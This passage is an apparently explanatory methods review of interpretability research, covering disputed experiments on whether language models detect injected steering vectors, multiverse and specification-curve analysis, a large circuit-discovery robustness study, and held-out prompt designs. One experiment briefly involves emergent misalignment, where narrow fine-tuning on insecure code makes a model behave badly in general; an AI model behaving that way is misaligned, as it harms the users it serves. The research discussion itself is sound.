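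The scale matters even more for another experiment in the post. Training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in general, which is called emergent misalignment. Vogel had a model trained this way process the opening messages, then switched back to the original model for the question. With the document, the probability of " yes" rose from 0.757% to 6.0% on the detection question and from 0.001% to 0.016% on the control questions. The rise on the detection question was 350 times as large in percentage points, and Vogel concluded that the model had detected the switch. In log-odds, the rise was smaller on the detection question (2.1) than on the control questions (about 2.8).

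Vogel also built a steering vector for emergent misalignment and halved its strength because the weaker version produced a larger shift towards " yes". Vogel discloses this in the post, so readers can treat the reported shift as a selected result.

### Confusion or detection

An earlier post, *Introspection or confusion?*, had argued that the effect was noise. It injected a vector for capital letters into Mistral-Small (22 billion parameters) and plotted the logit difference between "Yes" and "No" against injection strength. The curve rose for both "Do you detect an injected thought?" and "Do you believe that 1+1=3?".

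The two logit-difference curves had the same shape but crossed zero at different strengths, so at a strength of about 6 the model answered "Yes" to the detection question and "No" to the arithmetic question. Someone who recorded only the answers would have concluded that the model had detected the injected concept. The author attributed the shared shape to a generic disturbance that pushes a very negative logit difference back towards zero, whatever the question.

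The same author raised this objection with Vogel and suspected that the injection layers were cherry-picked. Vogel replied that these layers, the middle third of the model, were the first ones tried and had been chosen in advance for theoretical reasons. A later sweep found a range with a stronger signal, but Vogel did not use it because steering in that range lost other desirable properties. On this account, selecting layers did not inflate the results.

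Vogel also argued that noise could not easily explain the result for the wrong-location prompt, where the probability of " yes" started higher but moved less. *Introspection or confusion?* steered the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, and this adds noise that Vogel's design avoids.

After reading the reply, the critic accepted that something like introspection was occurring, but still thought yes-or-no questions made it hard to separate from noise. The critic therefore designed another test, in *Introspection via localization*. The model sees five numbered sentences, the researcher injects a vector over one of them, and the model has to give that sentence's number. A general drift towards "yes" doesn't help the model pick the right number. In each trial, the researcher injects the same vector into each sentence in turn, so a model that always chose the same number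 would score exactly 20%, the chance rate.

Models with about a billion parameters or more beat chance, and larger models did better. In a sweep over the layers of Gemma 3 27B, accuracy reached 98% at layer 18. That is the best result from up to 62 layers, with 50 predictions at each, so the true accuracy may be a few points lower. But guessing would score 20%, and choosing the best layer would not raise that to 98%.

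Someone else later reran the original critic's yes-or-no test on two Gemma 2 models and posted mixed results in a comment on *Introspection or confusion?*. For "sandwich", the answer to the detection question moved towards "yes" well before the answer to the control did. For "water", the two answers moved more closely together. A researcher who tried only one of these words could have concluded either that the shift showed detection or that it didn't, depending on the word.

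### Twenty-four prompts in three models

Vogel, now publishing as Pearson-Vogel, then worked with three co-authors on a larger version, *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026). They combined each of four ways of asking the question with each of six supplementary texts, and ran all 24 prompts with nine concepts and ten random seeds.

One version of the question asked about an injected thought, as before. Another wrongly attributed the change to fine-tuning, a vague one asked whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", and a poetic one asked whether anything was echoing. The supplementary text was the explanatory document, filler, a poetic passage about attention, a cheerful text about balcony gardening, a history of introspection in psychology, or nothing.

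Accuracy was the average of P(yes) with an injection and P(no) without one, so 50% is chance, and a lower score means that the injection made " yes" less likely. In the 32B Qwen model, the original question scored 50.1% with no added text, and adding the explanatory document raised this to 70%. Across the six texts, its score ranged from 42% to 70%. But the vague question scored between 68% and 84% depending on the text, and its score with lorem ipsum was the highest of all 24 prompts.

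The vague question may also be easier because a model can answer it correctly without detecting that anyone interfered. If a leftover trace of the vector makes cats prominent, the model would be right to say that some concept seems salient. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

They repeated the grid on two larger models, with three seeds each. These are the accuracies for the original question:

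| Model | No added text | Explanatory document |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 70% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |

The document improves accuracy for both Qwen models and greatly reduces it for Llama. With the document, Llama answered "yes" on 97% of trials without an injection. Its accuracy of 37.9% implies that it answered "yes" on about 73% of trials with one, so the injection made "yes" less likely instead of more likely.

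In Qwen2.5-72B, the explanatory document did no better than other texts, and accuracy reached 96.6% with the poetic passage and the question that wrongly named fine-tuning as the cause. Inaccurate prompts therefore don't always hurt introspection. Vogel had concluded that they do from the wrong-location prompt, and this may be true of that sentence in the model Vogel tested.

Prompt choice can also make two groups appear to contradict each other. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues note that Singh and colleagues, in *Can LLMs introspect? A reality check* (2026), could not reproduce the effect in Qwen2.5-72B. In the grid, the same model scored 55% on the original question without added text, and between 79% and 94% when any of the five texts was added, including the one about gardening.

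New control questions changed another conclusion. Vogel's post had kept only questions with almost no chance of a " yes". The paper added some with a starting chance near 50%, such as whether a calzone is a pizza, and some that often confuse the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids. In the emergent misalignment experiments, the questions that started near 50% shifted by 16.6 and 11.9 percentage points on average, while the detection questions shifted by 2.0 and 0.8. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues therefore no longer interpret those results as detection. The log-odds from the original post would have supported the same conclusion.

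For concept vectors, answers to the confusing questions shifted by up to 25.8 points with the original prompt wording. With several of the added texts, they shifted more than answers to the detection question did. With the explanatory document, answers to the detection question shifted by 39.1 points, which was still more than the shift for the confusing questions.

The abstract reports that, with the document, the chance of a correct "yes" rises from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rise by 0.6 points. It counts in the result's favour that this is a planned comparison and not the best cell of the grid, although Vogel had already seen the same document work in the same model with two of the nine concepts. The abstract of *Latent Introspection* listed by the machine-learning conference ICML describes the effect as heavily dependent on context. The November 2026 abstract omits this, though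 that version's limitations section calls the results highly prompt-dependent. Neither abstract mentions the filler text or the reversal in Llama.

### Control questions that resemble the detection question

Most control questions in this dispute are about facts. They differ from the detection question in topic, in how sure the model is of the answer, and in whether the prompt has suggested that "yes" might be true. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection*, tried controls that keep more of the original set-up. They injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B and graded the models' written answers. Without steering, neither model ever reported an injection.

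On 20 factual questions, steering had little effect in most cases. One exception was "Do you have a special interest in fruits?", to which Qwen answered "yes" on 22.7% of steered trials. In the main experiment, when Qwen reported an injected thought but named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 75% of the time.

They then still explained that something would happen on half of the trials, but changed the event. When asked whether it had hands it could feel, the steered model claimed to have them in up to 29% of trials. When asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind, it answered "yes" up to 16% of the time. Detection rates for real injections were still higher, at 30% to 60%, but the gap was much smaller than with factual questions.

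The most demanding control showed the steered model a conversation between a researcher and another AI model and asked whether anyone had injected a thought into the other model. The only evidence was that the other model had replied "Ok." The steered models often reported an injection anyway, at some layers as often as they reported one in themselves. At earlier layers, they reported injections in themselves more often than in the other model, by up to 51 percentage points in Qwen and 15 in Llama. Lederman and Mahowald at first took this gap as evidence that the models had direct access to their own states.

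They later lost confidence in that interpretation. The prompt about another model was much longer, so they wrote equally long prompts about the model itself. Detection at the early layers then fell about as low as it had for the other model, so length had produced much of the gap they had attributed to self-access. With a short prompt about another model, the rates rose sharply, though they often stayed below those for the model itself.

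For Llama, they kept only the strengths at which detection reached at least 25% at some layer, and put the weaker strengths in an appendix. The main results therefore describe how Llama behaves at strengths where the effect is known to occur.

### One average over fourteen models

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case that the yes-or-no test measures only a general shift towards "yes". They injected vectors over one sentence in a prompt to Llama 3.1 8B and compared the logit differences for the detection question with those for factual questions at 40 combinations of layer and strength. The two sets had a correlation of 0.999 and an average gap of −0.01 logits.

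Their accuracy figures can be misleading. Injecting at the first layer with the greatest strength gave 97.3% accuracy after they adjusted for the model's initial preference for "NO". That preference was 3.96 logits and the injection reduced it by 3.19, so on average the model still favoured "NO". Answers to the factual questions shifted by a similar amount, 3.22 logits.

Part of the close match between the two kinds of question may come from how Hahami and colleagues measured the baseline. Vectors injected near the last layer have little chance to affect an answer several tokens later, yet the shift there is still about −0.4 logits for both kinds of question.

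In *Introspection or entropy?*, Sridharan (2026) ran a similar comparison on 14 open models with 50 concepts, seven layers and five strengths. The score was the shift on the detection question minus the shift on factual questions, both in logits. It averaged +0.013, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.138 to +0.163. Sridharan takes this mostly as evidence against introspection.

Scores varied widely around the average. One small Qwen model scored +4.14 and Llama-3B scored +3.27, while OLMo-7B scored −2.79 and Qwen-32B scored −2.83. A researcher who studied only one model could therefore have reported a large advantage or a large disadvantage for detection. The published interval is too narrow for a claim about models in general. An interval that treats each model as one observation would extend at least 1.06 logits on either side of the mean, given those four scores among the 14. The data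 therefore can't rule out an advantage for detection in a typical model.

Sridharan attributes the shifts to regression towards uncertainty, in which a model moves further towards "yes" the more strongly it favoured "no" before the injection. This explanation also predicts that answers to questions where "yes" is obviously correct, such as whether the Earth is round, will shift towards "no". They did in several models, but not all.

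Vogel's results do not fit a simple version of this account. In the long prompt with the document, the detection question started at −4.9 and moved all the way to zero. The control questions started much further from zero, near −11.5, but covered only about 14% of the distance. Comparing the prompts by the share of the distance covered also gives a third ranking, with the document prompt first again at 103% and the wrong-location and filler prompts at 63% each.

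In another test, Sridharan asked models whether they detected a thought about oceans and injected either "oceans" or a distant concept such as "masquerades". No model shifted significantly more towards "yes" for the matching concept than for the distant one.

Vogel objected that Sridharan had left the steering on while the model answered. This adds noise to the answer and makes the injected word more likely, so a model could name the concept without having detected it. The objection is fair and limits what Sridharan's results imply about Vogel's experiment. It does not apply to Hahami and colleagues, who steered only the tokens of one sentence and still found no difference between detection and factual questions. They used a much smaller model and no explanatory document, so their result and Vogel's could both be right.

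### Which findings survive

Whether an explanatory document improves detection depends on the model and on the scale used to measure the effect. Filler of the same length did as well as the document in Vogel's test when measured in log-odds, and the document made detection worse in Llama-3.3-70B. The claim that a shift towards "yes" is specific to the detection question depends on the model and the control questions. It looks strong when the control questions are about penguins and much weaker when they are about having hands.

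Pearson-Vogel and colleagues replaced each concept vector with random noise of the same size. Over 16 of the 24 prompts, noise raised P(yes) by an average of 0.24 percentage points and concept vectors raised it by 21.1. The largest effect of noise was 10.9 points, on a prompt where concept vectors produced 45.1. For any one prompt, both start from the same probability, so measuring the change in log-odds instead cannot reverse their order. In the 32B Qwen model, with the steering removed before the question, the "yes" answers are therefore a response to something more specific than disturbance. *Introspection or confusion?* reports that random vectors worked about as well as concept vectors in Mistral, but there the steering was still active when the model answered.

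The localization result is the most secure, because two groups found it in several models and a bias towards "yes" cannot produce it. Hahami and colleagues, who found nothing in the yes-or-no test, found that a model could identify which of ten sentences had the injection with up to 88% accuracy, where chance was 10%. The same model could tell which of two sentences had the stronger injection with up to 83% accuracy, where chance was 50%. Both figures come from the best of many settings, which exaggerates the size of the effect but doesn't explain its existence. Both abilities disappeared when the injection came after the early layers.

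It is less clear what localization shows. A commenter on *Introspection via localization* asked Qwen 2.5 14B which sentence was most abstract, and the model picked the injected sentence at least as often as when asked about injected thoughts. The vectors came from pairs such as "dog" and "animal", so they may have made the model treat the sentence as more abstract. When the post's author asked which sentence the model preferred, it picked the injected one only at chance rates, so the injection does not simply make the model choose that sentence whatever the question. But a model could pass the test by treating the altered sentence as unusual text, without recognizing that the change was internal.

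The evidence that models can identify which concept was injected is mixed. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues removed the steering, listed the nine concepts in random order, and used the logit lens to read the model's choice a few layers before the end. They measured success in bits of mutual information, where 0 means the choice reveals nothing about the injected concept and 3.17 means the choice always reveals the concept. The original question with the document gave 1.05 bits. The poetic question with the history of introspection gave the highest value, 1.66 bits. They state that this is the maximum of 24 conditions, so some of it is probably luck.

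They also point out that every condition gave at least 0.52 bits of mutual information. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because small samples produce some mutual information by chance. With ten trials for each of nine concepts, a model that named concepts at random would score about 0.6 bits on average. The chance level for the real model is probably lower, because it chose some concepts far more often than others, but only rerunning the analysis with shuffled labels would show how much lower.

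The results for individual concepts are more informative. With the document, the model chose "programming" 99.7% of the time when that was the injected concept, compared with an average of 43% over all injections. For "truth" the figures were 96% and 32%. The model rarely identified cats or bread, the two concepts with which Vogel first showed a shift towards "yes". It chose "cats" 0.4% of the time when cats was injected, and "bread" 0.2% of the time when bread was injected.

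## Studies that run and report every combination of settings

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues published results for all 24 of their prompts. Researchers can do the same for choices other than the prompt by listing the defensible options for each, running every combination and publishing all the results.

### Multiverse analysis and the specification curve

A group of psychologists and statisticians named this approach multiverse analysis in 2016. They reanalyzed a study of 275 women that had reported that single women were less religious on fertile days of their cycle, while women in relationships were more religious (p = 0.012). To analyze the questionnaires, the original researchers had to decide which days counted as fertile, who counted as single and whom to exclude. The 2016 group took alternative options from the same researchers' other papers where they could, which gave 120 workable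 combinations. Only seven of these produced a significant result at p < 0.05.

The grid also showed where a result was fragile. In a second study, the finding about social attitudes depended largely on how women who had ticked "dating or involved with only one partner" were classified. Counting them as single nearly always gave a significant result, and counting them as in a relationship never did. Recruiting more women would not have helped, so the fix was to rewrite the ambiguous question.

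Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, added a plot and a test. The plot sorts the estimates from smallest to largest, and marks under each one show which options produced it. They tried the method on a disputed claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Five decisions, such as which storms to leave out as outliers, gave 1,728 specifications. Feminine names were associated with more deaths in 1,704 of them, but the association was statistically significant in only 37.

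To see what chance would produce, Simonsohn and colleagues shuffled the names among the hurricanes 500 times and reran all 1,728 specifications each time. In 425 of the 500 shuffles, at least 37 specifications were significant. The near-unanimous direction of the estimates could also have arisen by chance (p = 0.16), because specifications run on the same data tend to agree whether or not there is an effect. The evidence was much stronger in a study of job applications. Applicants with distinctively Black names got fewer callbacks in all 90 specifications, 85 of them significantly, and shuffling the names almost never produced as strong a result (p < 0.002).

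The scrambled-label test described earlier for steering vectors works the same way. A researcher can apply it to a whole grid by comparing median shifts instead of the largest shifts.

### Circuit scores before the full grid

Interpretability researchers began by varying a few settings at a time. In 2024, Miller and colleagues re-scored the indirect object circuit and found that some seemingly minor settings affected its faithfulness score. Wang and colleagues had averaged the logit differences over all prompts, then divided the circuit's average by the full model's. Dividing for each prompt first and then averaging gives a much higher score, and a few individual prompts score tens of thousands of percent. Faithfulness was also higher when the recipient's name came second in the sentence, and it rose with the number of prompts used to calculate the replacement activations.

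Other settings change what an experiment measures. Miller and colleagues showed this with tiny models that researchers had compiled from a written program instead of training, so the right circuit should have been known. Three search methods had failed to recover it. In one model, the supposedly right circuit included a connection whose only useful information was the position of each word, which is the same in every prompt. The search methods replaced activations with values from another prompt, which keeps that information, whereas replacing them with zero destroys it. Once Miller and colleagues redefined the right circuit to match the replacement the methods used, all three found it perfectly.

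Two specifications can therefore give different results because they measure different things. Miller and colleagues recommended that researchers describe their procedure precisely and decide which task they expect the circuit to perform. Mueller and colleagues later built a benchmark that standardises the settings so that researchers can compare methods. Mahale (2026) instead varied seven settings together in *Explanation Multiplicity*, using the software that Miller and colleagues released.

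### Mahale's 15,840 specifications

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how those systems reach decisions. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts, given the same model and the same tool, would file the same explanation. Mahale tested this with GPT-2 small on indirect object identification and took every analysis option from a published implementation.

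The full plan had 18,480 specifications. One of the seven search objectives crashed on every run, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these (52%), no circuit met the required threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, and a fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim, such as that the behaviour comes from a sparse mechanism in the late layers. At the main level of detail, the claim names a band of layers (early, middle or late) and a size class (sparse, moderate or distributed), which gives nine possible claims.

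Mahale summarised the disagreement with two numbers. The flip rate is the chance that two specifications picked at random give different claims, and the modal share is the proportion that give the commonest claim. With $N$ specifications, of which $n_c$ give claim $c$:

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}, \qquad \pi^* = \frac{\max_c n_c}{N}$$

Suppose ten specifications give five "early" claims, three "late" and two "middle". The modal share is 50%, because five of the ten claims are "early". Of the 45 possible pairs, 10 agree on "early", three on "late" and one on "middle". The other 31 disagree, so the flip rate is 31/45, or 69%. The flip rate can't reach 100% in a large grid with few possible claims; with nine possible claims, the maximum is about 89%.

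Mahale's flip rate was 73.2%. The most common claim, a distributed mechanism in the early layers, had a modal share of 41.1%. The second most common, at 28.5%, was a contradictory claim of a sparse mechanism in the late layers. Mahale proposes that a claim should be fit to file only if its modal share reaches a threshold, and the most lenient threshold considered was 80%. Even the vaguest version of the claim, with only two possible wordings, had a modal share of 73% and flipped on 39.5% of pairs. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of its connections.

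### Which choices drive the disagreement

To see how much each choice contributes, Mahale recalculated the flip rate using only pairs that had the same option for that choice.

| Choice | Options run | Flip rate with this choice fixed | Reduction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric for scoring the circuit | 4 | 59.4% | 13.8 |
| What replaces a knocked-out activation | 7 | 70.1% | 3.0 |
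| Objective the search uses | 6 | 70.2% | 3.0 |
| Threshold for accepting a circuit | 3 | 70.7% | 2.5 |
| Kind of corrupted prompt | 4 | 70.9% | 2.2 |
| Prompt variant | 2 | 72.3% | 0.8 |
| Random seed (which prompts are sampled) | 5 | 73.1% | 0.1 |

The metric matters most, but the four metrics don't all measure the same thing. Sufficiency measures how well the circuit works alone, while comprehensiveness measures how much performance drops when the circuit is removed. Some of the flips are therefore between conclusions about different properties of the circuit. The discard rate was 52% overall but varied widely by metric. Only 13 of the 3,960 specifications that used comprehensiveness failed to yield a circuit, compared with 78% of those that used sufficiency and 68% of those that used the logit difference. As a result, comprehensiveness accounts for 52% of the surviving specifications,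 up from 25% of all specifications.

Fixing the prompt variant removed less than one percentage point of the disagreement, but this doesn't show that wording is harmless. The calculation measures how much disagreement would remain if everyone used the same wording and still differed on the six other choices. Those choices already make most pairs disagree, so differences in wording can add little to the total. A researcher who has already settled the other choices needs to know how often changing only the wording changes the result, which requires a different calculation.

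Two variants of one task are also too few to represent the range of possible wordings. GPT-2 small may be a lenient test, because in Franco and colleagues' experiment its circuits for this task didn't group by wording, while Pythia-160M's did.

### Circuit size

Much of the disagreement is between very small and very large circuits. The circuits had from 10 to 10,000 of the model's 32,491 connections, and 60% of the surviving specifications produced a circuit of one of those two sizes. Neither is a good explanation, because the ten-connection circuits were right on about 51% of prompts, close to guessing between two names, and the 10,000-connection circuits contain almost a third of the model's connections.

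Differences in circuit size also account for much of the low overlap. A circuit of 10 connections and one of 10,000 can't overlap by more than 0.1%, even if the larger one contains all of the smaller one. By Mahale's counts for each size, 47% of all pairs differ in size by a factor of 25 or more, so their overlap can't exceed 4%.

Mahale reports that comparing only circuits of the same size cuts the flip rate from 73% to 27%, more than fixing any of the seven choices does. The rate stays at 27% when the claim also leaves out size and names only the layers. But this average combines very different results for large and small circuits. At 5,000 connections and above, every circuit produced the same claim, probably because circuits that large touch nearly every component. At each size from 10 to 2,000 connections, the flip rate was between 34% and 58%. Two analysts who had agreed on 200 connections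 would still have made different claims about half the time.

Fixing one choice at a time can miss choices that matter in combination. Mahale attributes 79% of the variation in circuit size to the interaction between the replacement method and the kind of corrupted prompt. Since circuit size accounts for so much of the disagreement, fixing both choices together might reduce the flip rate far more than would be expected from the reductions of 3.0 and 2.2 points when each is fixed alone.

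Holding size fixed also reversed the comparison with random circuits. Across all sizes, random circuits of matching sizes disagreed less than the real ones (68% against 73%), which made the search look worse than chance. With size held fixed, the random circuits disagreed more (42% against 27%). The search beat chance at every size up to 200 connections. Between 500 and 2,000 connections, it appears to do worse than chance because random circuits of that size touch so many components that they nearly always lead to the same claim.

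Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits with different connections may still do the same computation. Mahale therefore checked whether pairs of circuits were right and wrong on the same examples. The circuits in a pair agreed on 60% of examples, barely more than unrelated circuits with the same accuracies would. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. Such a low value is unsurprising for circuits that perform near chance, but kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size. This is evidence against a shared mechanism only if both circuits in a pair were tested on the same prompts, and the random seed changes which prompts a specification uses.

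### What registration did for the study

Before the main run, Mahale put the analysis plan in a public repository, with fixed decision rules and two draft abstracts, so that neither outcome could be presented as a surprise. An append-only log records each deviation, its date, and whether Mahale had already seen the affected result. Mahale did not fix the search objective that crashed, and reported the failure.

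Registering the plan made it harder to hide unwelcome results. The plan included a test of whether the claims differed more than the circuits' behaviour did, by at least 10 percentage points. The overall gap was 33 points, but it fell short of the required 10 at six of the ten sizes, and Mahale reports both findings. Registration couldn't ensure that the grid was well designed, though. Mahale admits to having believed two of the mistaken readings that the paper warns against, and to having corrected them only after the results were broken down further.

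The study covers one model and one task, and uses only options available in one software library. Mahale has registered a smaller replication on Pythia-160M but had not run it when the paper appeared in August 2026. The headline figure of 73% is a poor guide to how often two sensible analysts would disagree, because neither would accept many of the circuits. The flip rates at intermediate sizes are better evidence, and they are still high.

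### The same exercise for a model's behaviour

Vaccaro tested models' written answers, not their internals, for anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. The experiment crossed nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, giving 2,430 specifications. On the index used, 0 means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The results ranged from below 0, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.0.

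A researcher could therefore choose three models from different companies and report consistent, human-like anchoring. That would look like a robustness check even if most of the other specifications disagreed. Vaccaro calls the simulation illustrative and makes no claim about whether language models show anchoring.

The full range exaggerates the problem for anyone studying one model. Models may really differ in how strongly they anchor, and the distance of the anchor could reasonably matter, so variation across these factors may be a finding. Variation across system prompts or outlier rules is more troubling, because researchers usually treat those as details.

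### Reporting every template tried

Few researchers will run thousands of specifications, but any researcher can list the templates they tried. Suppose a researcher tests a steering vector for positive feeling by measuring how much it shifts the logit difference between " good" and " bad". The table below shows made-up results in logits, where {X} is an item such as "film" or "meal".

| Template, word for word | Items | Mean shift | Standard deviation across items | What happened to it |
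|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The {X} was" | 25 | 0.2 | 1.4 | Dropped after first results |
| "I thought the {X} was" | 25 | 0.4 | 1.5 | Dropped after first results |
| "Overall, the {X} was" | 25 | 1.3 | 1.6 | Kept as the main result |
| "Everyone said the {X} was" | 25 | −0.1 | 1.5 | Dropped after first results |
| "My verdict: the {X} was" | 10 | 0.6 | 1.7 | Stopped after 10 items |
| "Honestly, the {X} was" | 25 | 0.3 | 1.3 | Kept for an appendix |

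A paper that reported only the third row would show a shift of 1.3 with a standard error of 0.32, which looks reliable. The average shift across the whole table is 0.45, with a standard error of 0.19. Because there are only six templates, the 95% interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.95, so the average shift across wordings in general may be zero.

Readers can use the standard deviations and item counts to separate the effect of wording from noise, assuming each template had its own items. The variance of the six means is 0.23, and noise from the items accounts for about 0.12. The remaining 0.11 comes from wording, which puts τ, the spread of the effect across wordings, at roughly 0.33 logits, though six templates give only a rough estimate. The winning template should then show a shift of about 0.9 on new items, by the method used earlier for the best of 20 templates.

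The last column shows whether a template was dropped before or after the researcher saw its result. Dropping a template because its slot produced ungrammatical sentences is harmless if the researcher noticed the problem before running it. If the researcher noticed only after a disappointing result, the reader should count the template as one of those tried. Readers also need the exact wording to judge whether the templates are really different, since "Overall, the {X} was" and "Honestly, the {X} was" are nearly the same sentence.

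If the researcher also varied the answer tokens or the layer, each combination needs its own row in the table, which may have to be published as a data file. Vaccaro describes a researcher who tries fifteen prompts before settling on one. That isn't misconduct, but readers need to know that fifteen were tried in order to interpret the result.

### Padded grids

A researcher can make a sound result look fragile by adding poor specifications to the grid, or make a weak result look robust by adding near-copies of a favourable specification. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, describe a dispute in political science in which Ganslmeier and Vlandas ran 3.6 billion specifications and concluded that findings in the field were not robust. Auspurg replied that many of the specifications were unjustified and that some violated the assumptions of the statistical methods. The estimates were more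 stable without most of the unjustified specifications.

Simonsohn and colleagues would include only specifications that the researcher considers valid and that don't duplicate each other. *A traveler's guide to the multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021) distinguishes options that are equivalent in principle, options that are not, and options whose equivalence is unknown. Two paraphrases of a question are plausibly equivalent. Corrupted prompts that trace different information, such as a name's identity or its position, aren't equivalent and belong in separate grids with separate conclusions. The options that produced Mahale's circuits of 10 and 10,000 connections probably aren't equivalent either, although each came from published work.

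Reasonable people will still choose different sets of combinations to run. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman describe two teams that ran specification curves on the same three datasets about teenagers and digital technology. One team concluded that any association with well-being was small, while the other, which looked specifically at girls and social media, found a substantial negative association. The specification curves made it easier to see that the teams were asking different questions, though they didn't settle the disagreement.

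### Counting specifications as votes

A modal share gives every specification equal weight, and there is no justification for doing so. In the ten-specification example, "early" is the most common result, with five of the ten. If the researcher adds five slight variations on a specification that gives "late", then "late" becomes the most common, with eight of 15, although nobody has learned anything new about the model. Rohrer and colleagues warn of an "illusion of probability", in which readers assume that the most common result is the most likely to be true.

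One alternative is to treat every result in the grid as possible, however rare. This avoids weighting, but a single bad specification can widen the range of results. Rohrer and colleagues expect the approach to appeal to few readers. It is more useful to look at which choices change the result. Linde and colleagues propose doing this with a decision tree, pruned until only the most influential choices remain. Unlike Mahale's table, a tree can show choices that matter only in combination.

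To estimate an average over wordings, the researcher can fit a multilevel model, which also estimates how much variation comes from templates and how much from items. Rohrer and colleagues think multiverse analysis ultimately leads towards models of this kind. The average still depends on which templates are included, so near-copies should count as one template.

### Relying on the author's honesty

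Nobody outside the project can check that a list of templates is complete. A researcher can leave out or forget the ones that failed, and Rohrer and colleagues note that whole grids may go unpublished when they don't support the paper's main claim. Simonsohn and colleagues reply that hiding a family of results is harder than hiding a single one. Readers can easily see that a result is missing if a table has three templates and two token pairs but only five of the six combinations, though they can't tell if the researcher never mentions a template.

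Readers can check interpretability results more easily than psychology results. If the model is open and the paper gives the exact prompts and steering vector, anyone can write ten more templates and run them in minutes. This would show whether the published template is unusual, though not what the researcher discarded. A researcher can also reduce the need for trust by asking colleagues who haven't seen the results to write the templates.

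## Testing on prompts held out from selection

A new template is most informative if nobody looks at its results until every other choice is final. Held-out prompts are prompts that a researcher sets aside in this way and uses once, to test the final claim.

The held-out prompts have to be kept out of every choice. If a researcher holds out half the prompts but builds the steering vector from all of them, or picks the layer from a plot that includes all of them, the held-out half has already influenced the result. Kriegeskorte and colleagues demonstrated this flaw with brain scans. Other leaks are easier to miss, such as dropping prompts that the model gets wrong or choosing answer tokens by looking at the model's top-ranked tokens for every prompt.

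### What to hold out

What the researcher should set aside depends on the claim.

| Held out | Example | Inflated claim it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Choose with "film" and "meal", test with "hotel" and "concert" | The effect is as large as first measured |
| Templates | Choose with "The {X} was", test with "My verdict on the {X}:" | The effect holds across wordings |
| Answer tokens | Choose with " good" and " bad", test with " great" and " terrible" | The vector shifts sentiment, when it only favours one word |
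| Concepts | Choose the layer and strength for politeness, test them on formality and caution | The method works for concepts in general |

Machine-learning researchers usually shuffle all the prompts and split them at random, which amounts to a split by item. Suppose there are 24 templates with 25 items each, or 600 prompts. The chance that a random split into halves puts all 25 prompts from a given template on the same side is about 1 in 28 million. Both halves will therefore almost certainly contain the same 24 wordings, so the test doesn't measure whether the result holds for a new wording.

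This can be misleading, as the earlier example of 20 templates shows. The average effect across wordings there was only 0.10 logits. Suppose the researcher splits each template's 25 items at random, picks the best template on one half and tests it on the other. On average, the winner shows an effect of 1.33 logits on the first half and 0.81 on the second. The researcher would report a smaller but still solid effect on the held-out items, but a new template would still give only 0.10 on average.

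If both the items and the templates are new, a drop could come from either. Testing the winning template on new items before testing new templates separates the noise from the effect of wording.

### A design with 24 templates

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a steering vector for positive feeling shifts a model's logits towards positive words. The researcher has ten layers and five pairs of answer tokens to choose from, which makes 50 combinations.

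1. Write 24 templates and give each its own 25 items. Draw lots to assign 12 to development and 12 to a sealed file, and don't run the sealed ones.
2. Write down the selection rule: for each combination, average the shift over the 12 development templates, and choose the combination with the largest average. Build the vector from separate contrast pairs that use none of the 24 wordings.
3. Apply the rule and record the winning combination and its development effect.
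4. Run the sealed templates with that combination only, and report the average whatever it is.

The rule averages over templates because the claim is about wordings in general. With the same spread as before (0.5 logits between wordings and 1.5 between items), an average over 12 templates has a standard error of 0.17. If every combination truly shifts the logits by 0.40 and their errors are independent, the best of the 50 will show about 0.78 in development. The sealed templates played no part in the choice, so their expected average is 0.40. A report could then read:

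| Result | Value |
|---|---|
| Development effect (best of 50 combinations, 12 templates) | 0.78 logits |
| Held-out effect (one combination, 12 new templates) | 0.40 logits, 95% interval 0.03 to 0.77 |
| Shrinkage | 0.38 logits, or 49% of the development effect |

The abstract should report the held-out effect. The development effect is also worth reporting, because the shrinkage gives readers a rough idea of how much the search inflated the result. A different set of 12 sealed templates could easily have given a shrinkage of 0.2 or 0.55, so a shrinkage near zero doesn't prove that the search left the result uninflated.

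Sealing only six templates would leave more for development but raise the standard error of the held-out effect to 0.24. If a program can apply the rule without human judgement, the researcher can instead use each half in turn to test the choice made on the other. Averaging the two held-out effects lowers the standard error to roughly 0.12. But the two halves may lead to different layers, and then the average measures how well the rule works rather than the effect at any one layer.

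### Picking the best circuit on purpose

In some methods, selection is part of the procedure. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, look for the connections a model uses to answer one particular prompt, such as an exam question. They noticed that a circuit traced on the prompt itself may reproduce the model's answer badly while one traced on a paraphrase reproduces it well. Their algorithm, best-of-N sampling, exploits this:

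1. Collect up to nine paraphrases of the query. GPT-4o wrote them for the exam questions. For arithmetic, Wu and Barez reordered the numbers, and for indirect object identification they used other sentences from the dataset.
2. Score every connection in the model on the query, then again on each paraphrase, using the gradient method EAP-IG.
3. Take the highest-scoring connections from each set of scores, which gives up to ten circuits of the same size.
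4. Run each circuit on the original query and keep the one that comes closest to the full model.

"Closest" means the highest normalized deviation faithfulness:

$$\text{NDF} = 1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{circuit}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{corrupted}}}\right|,\ 1\right)$$

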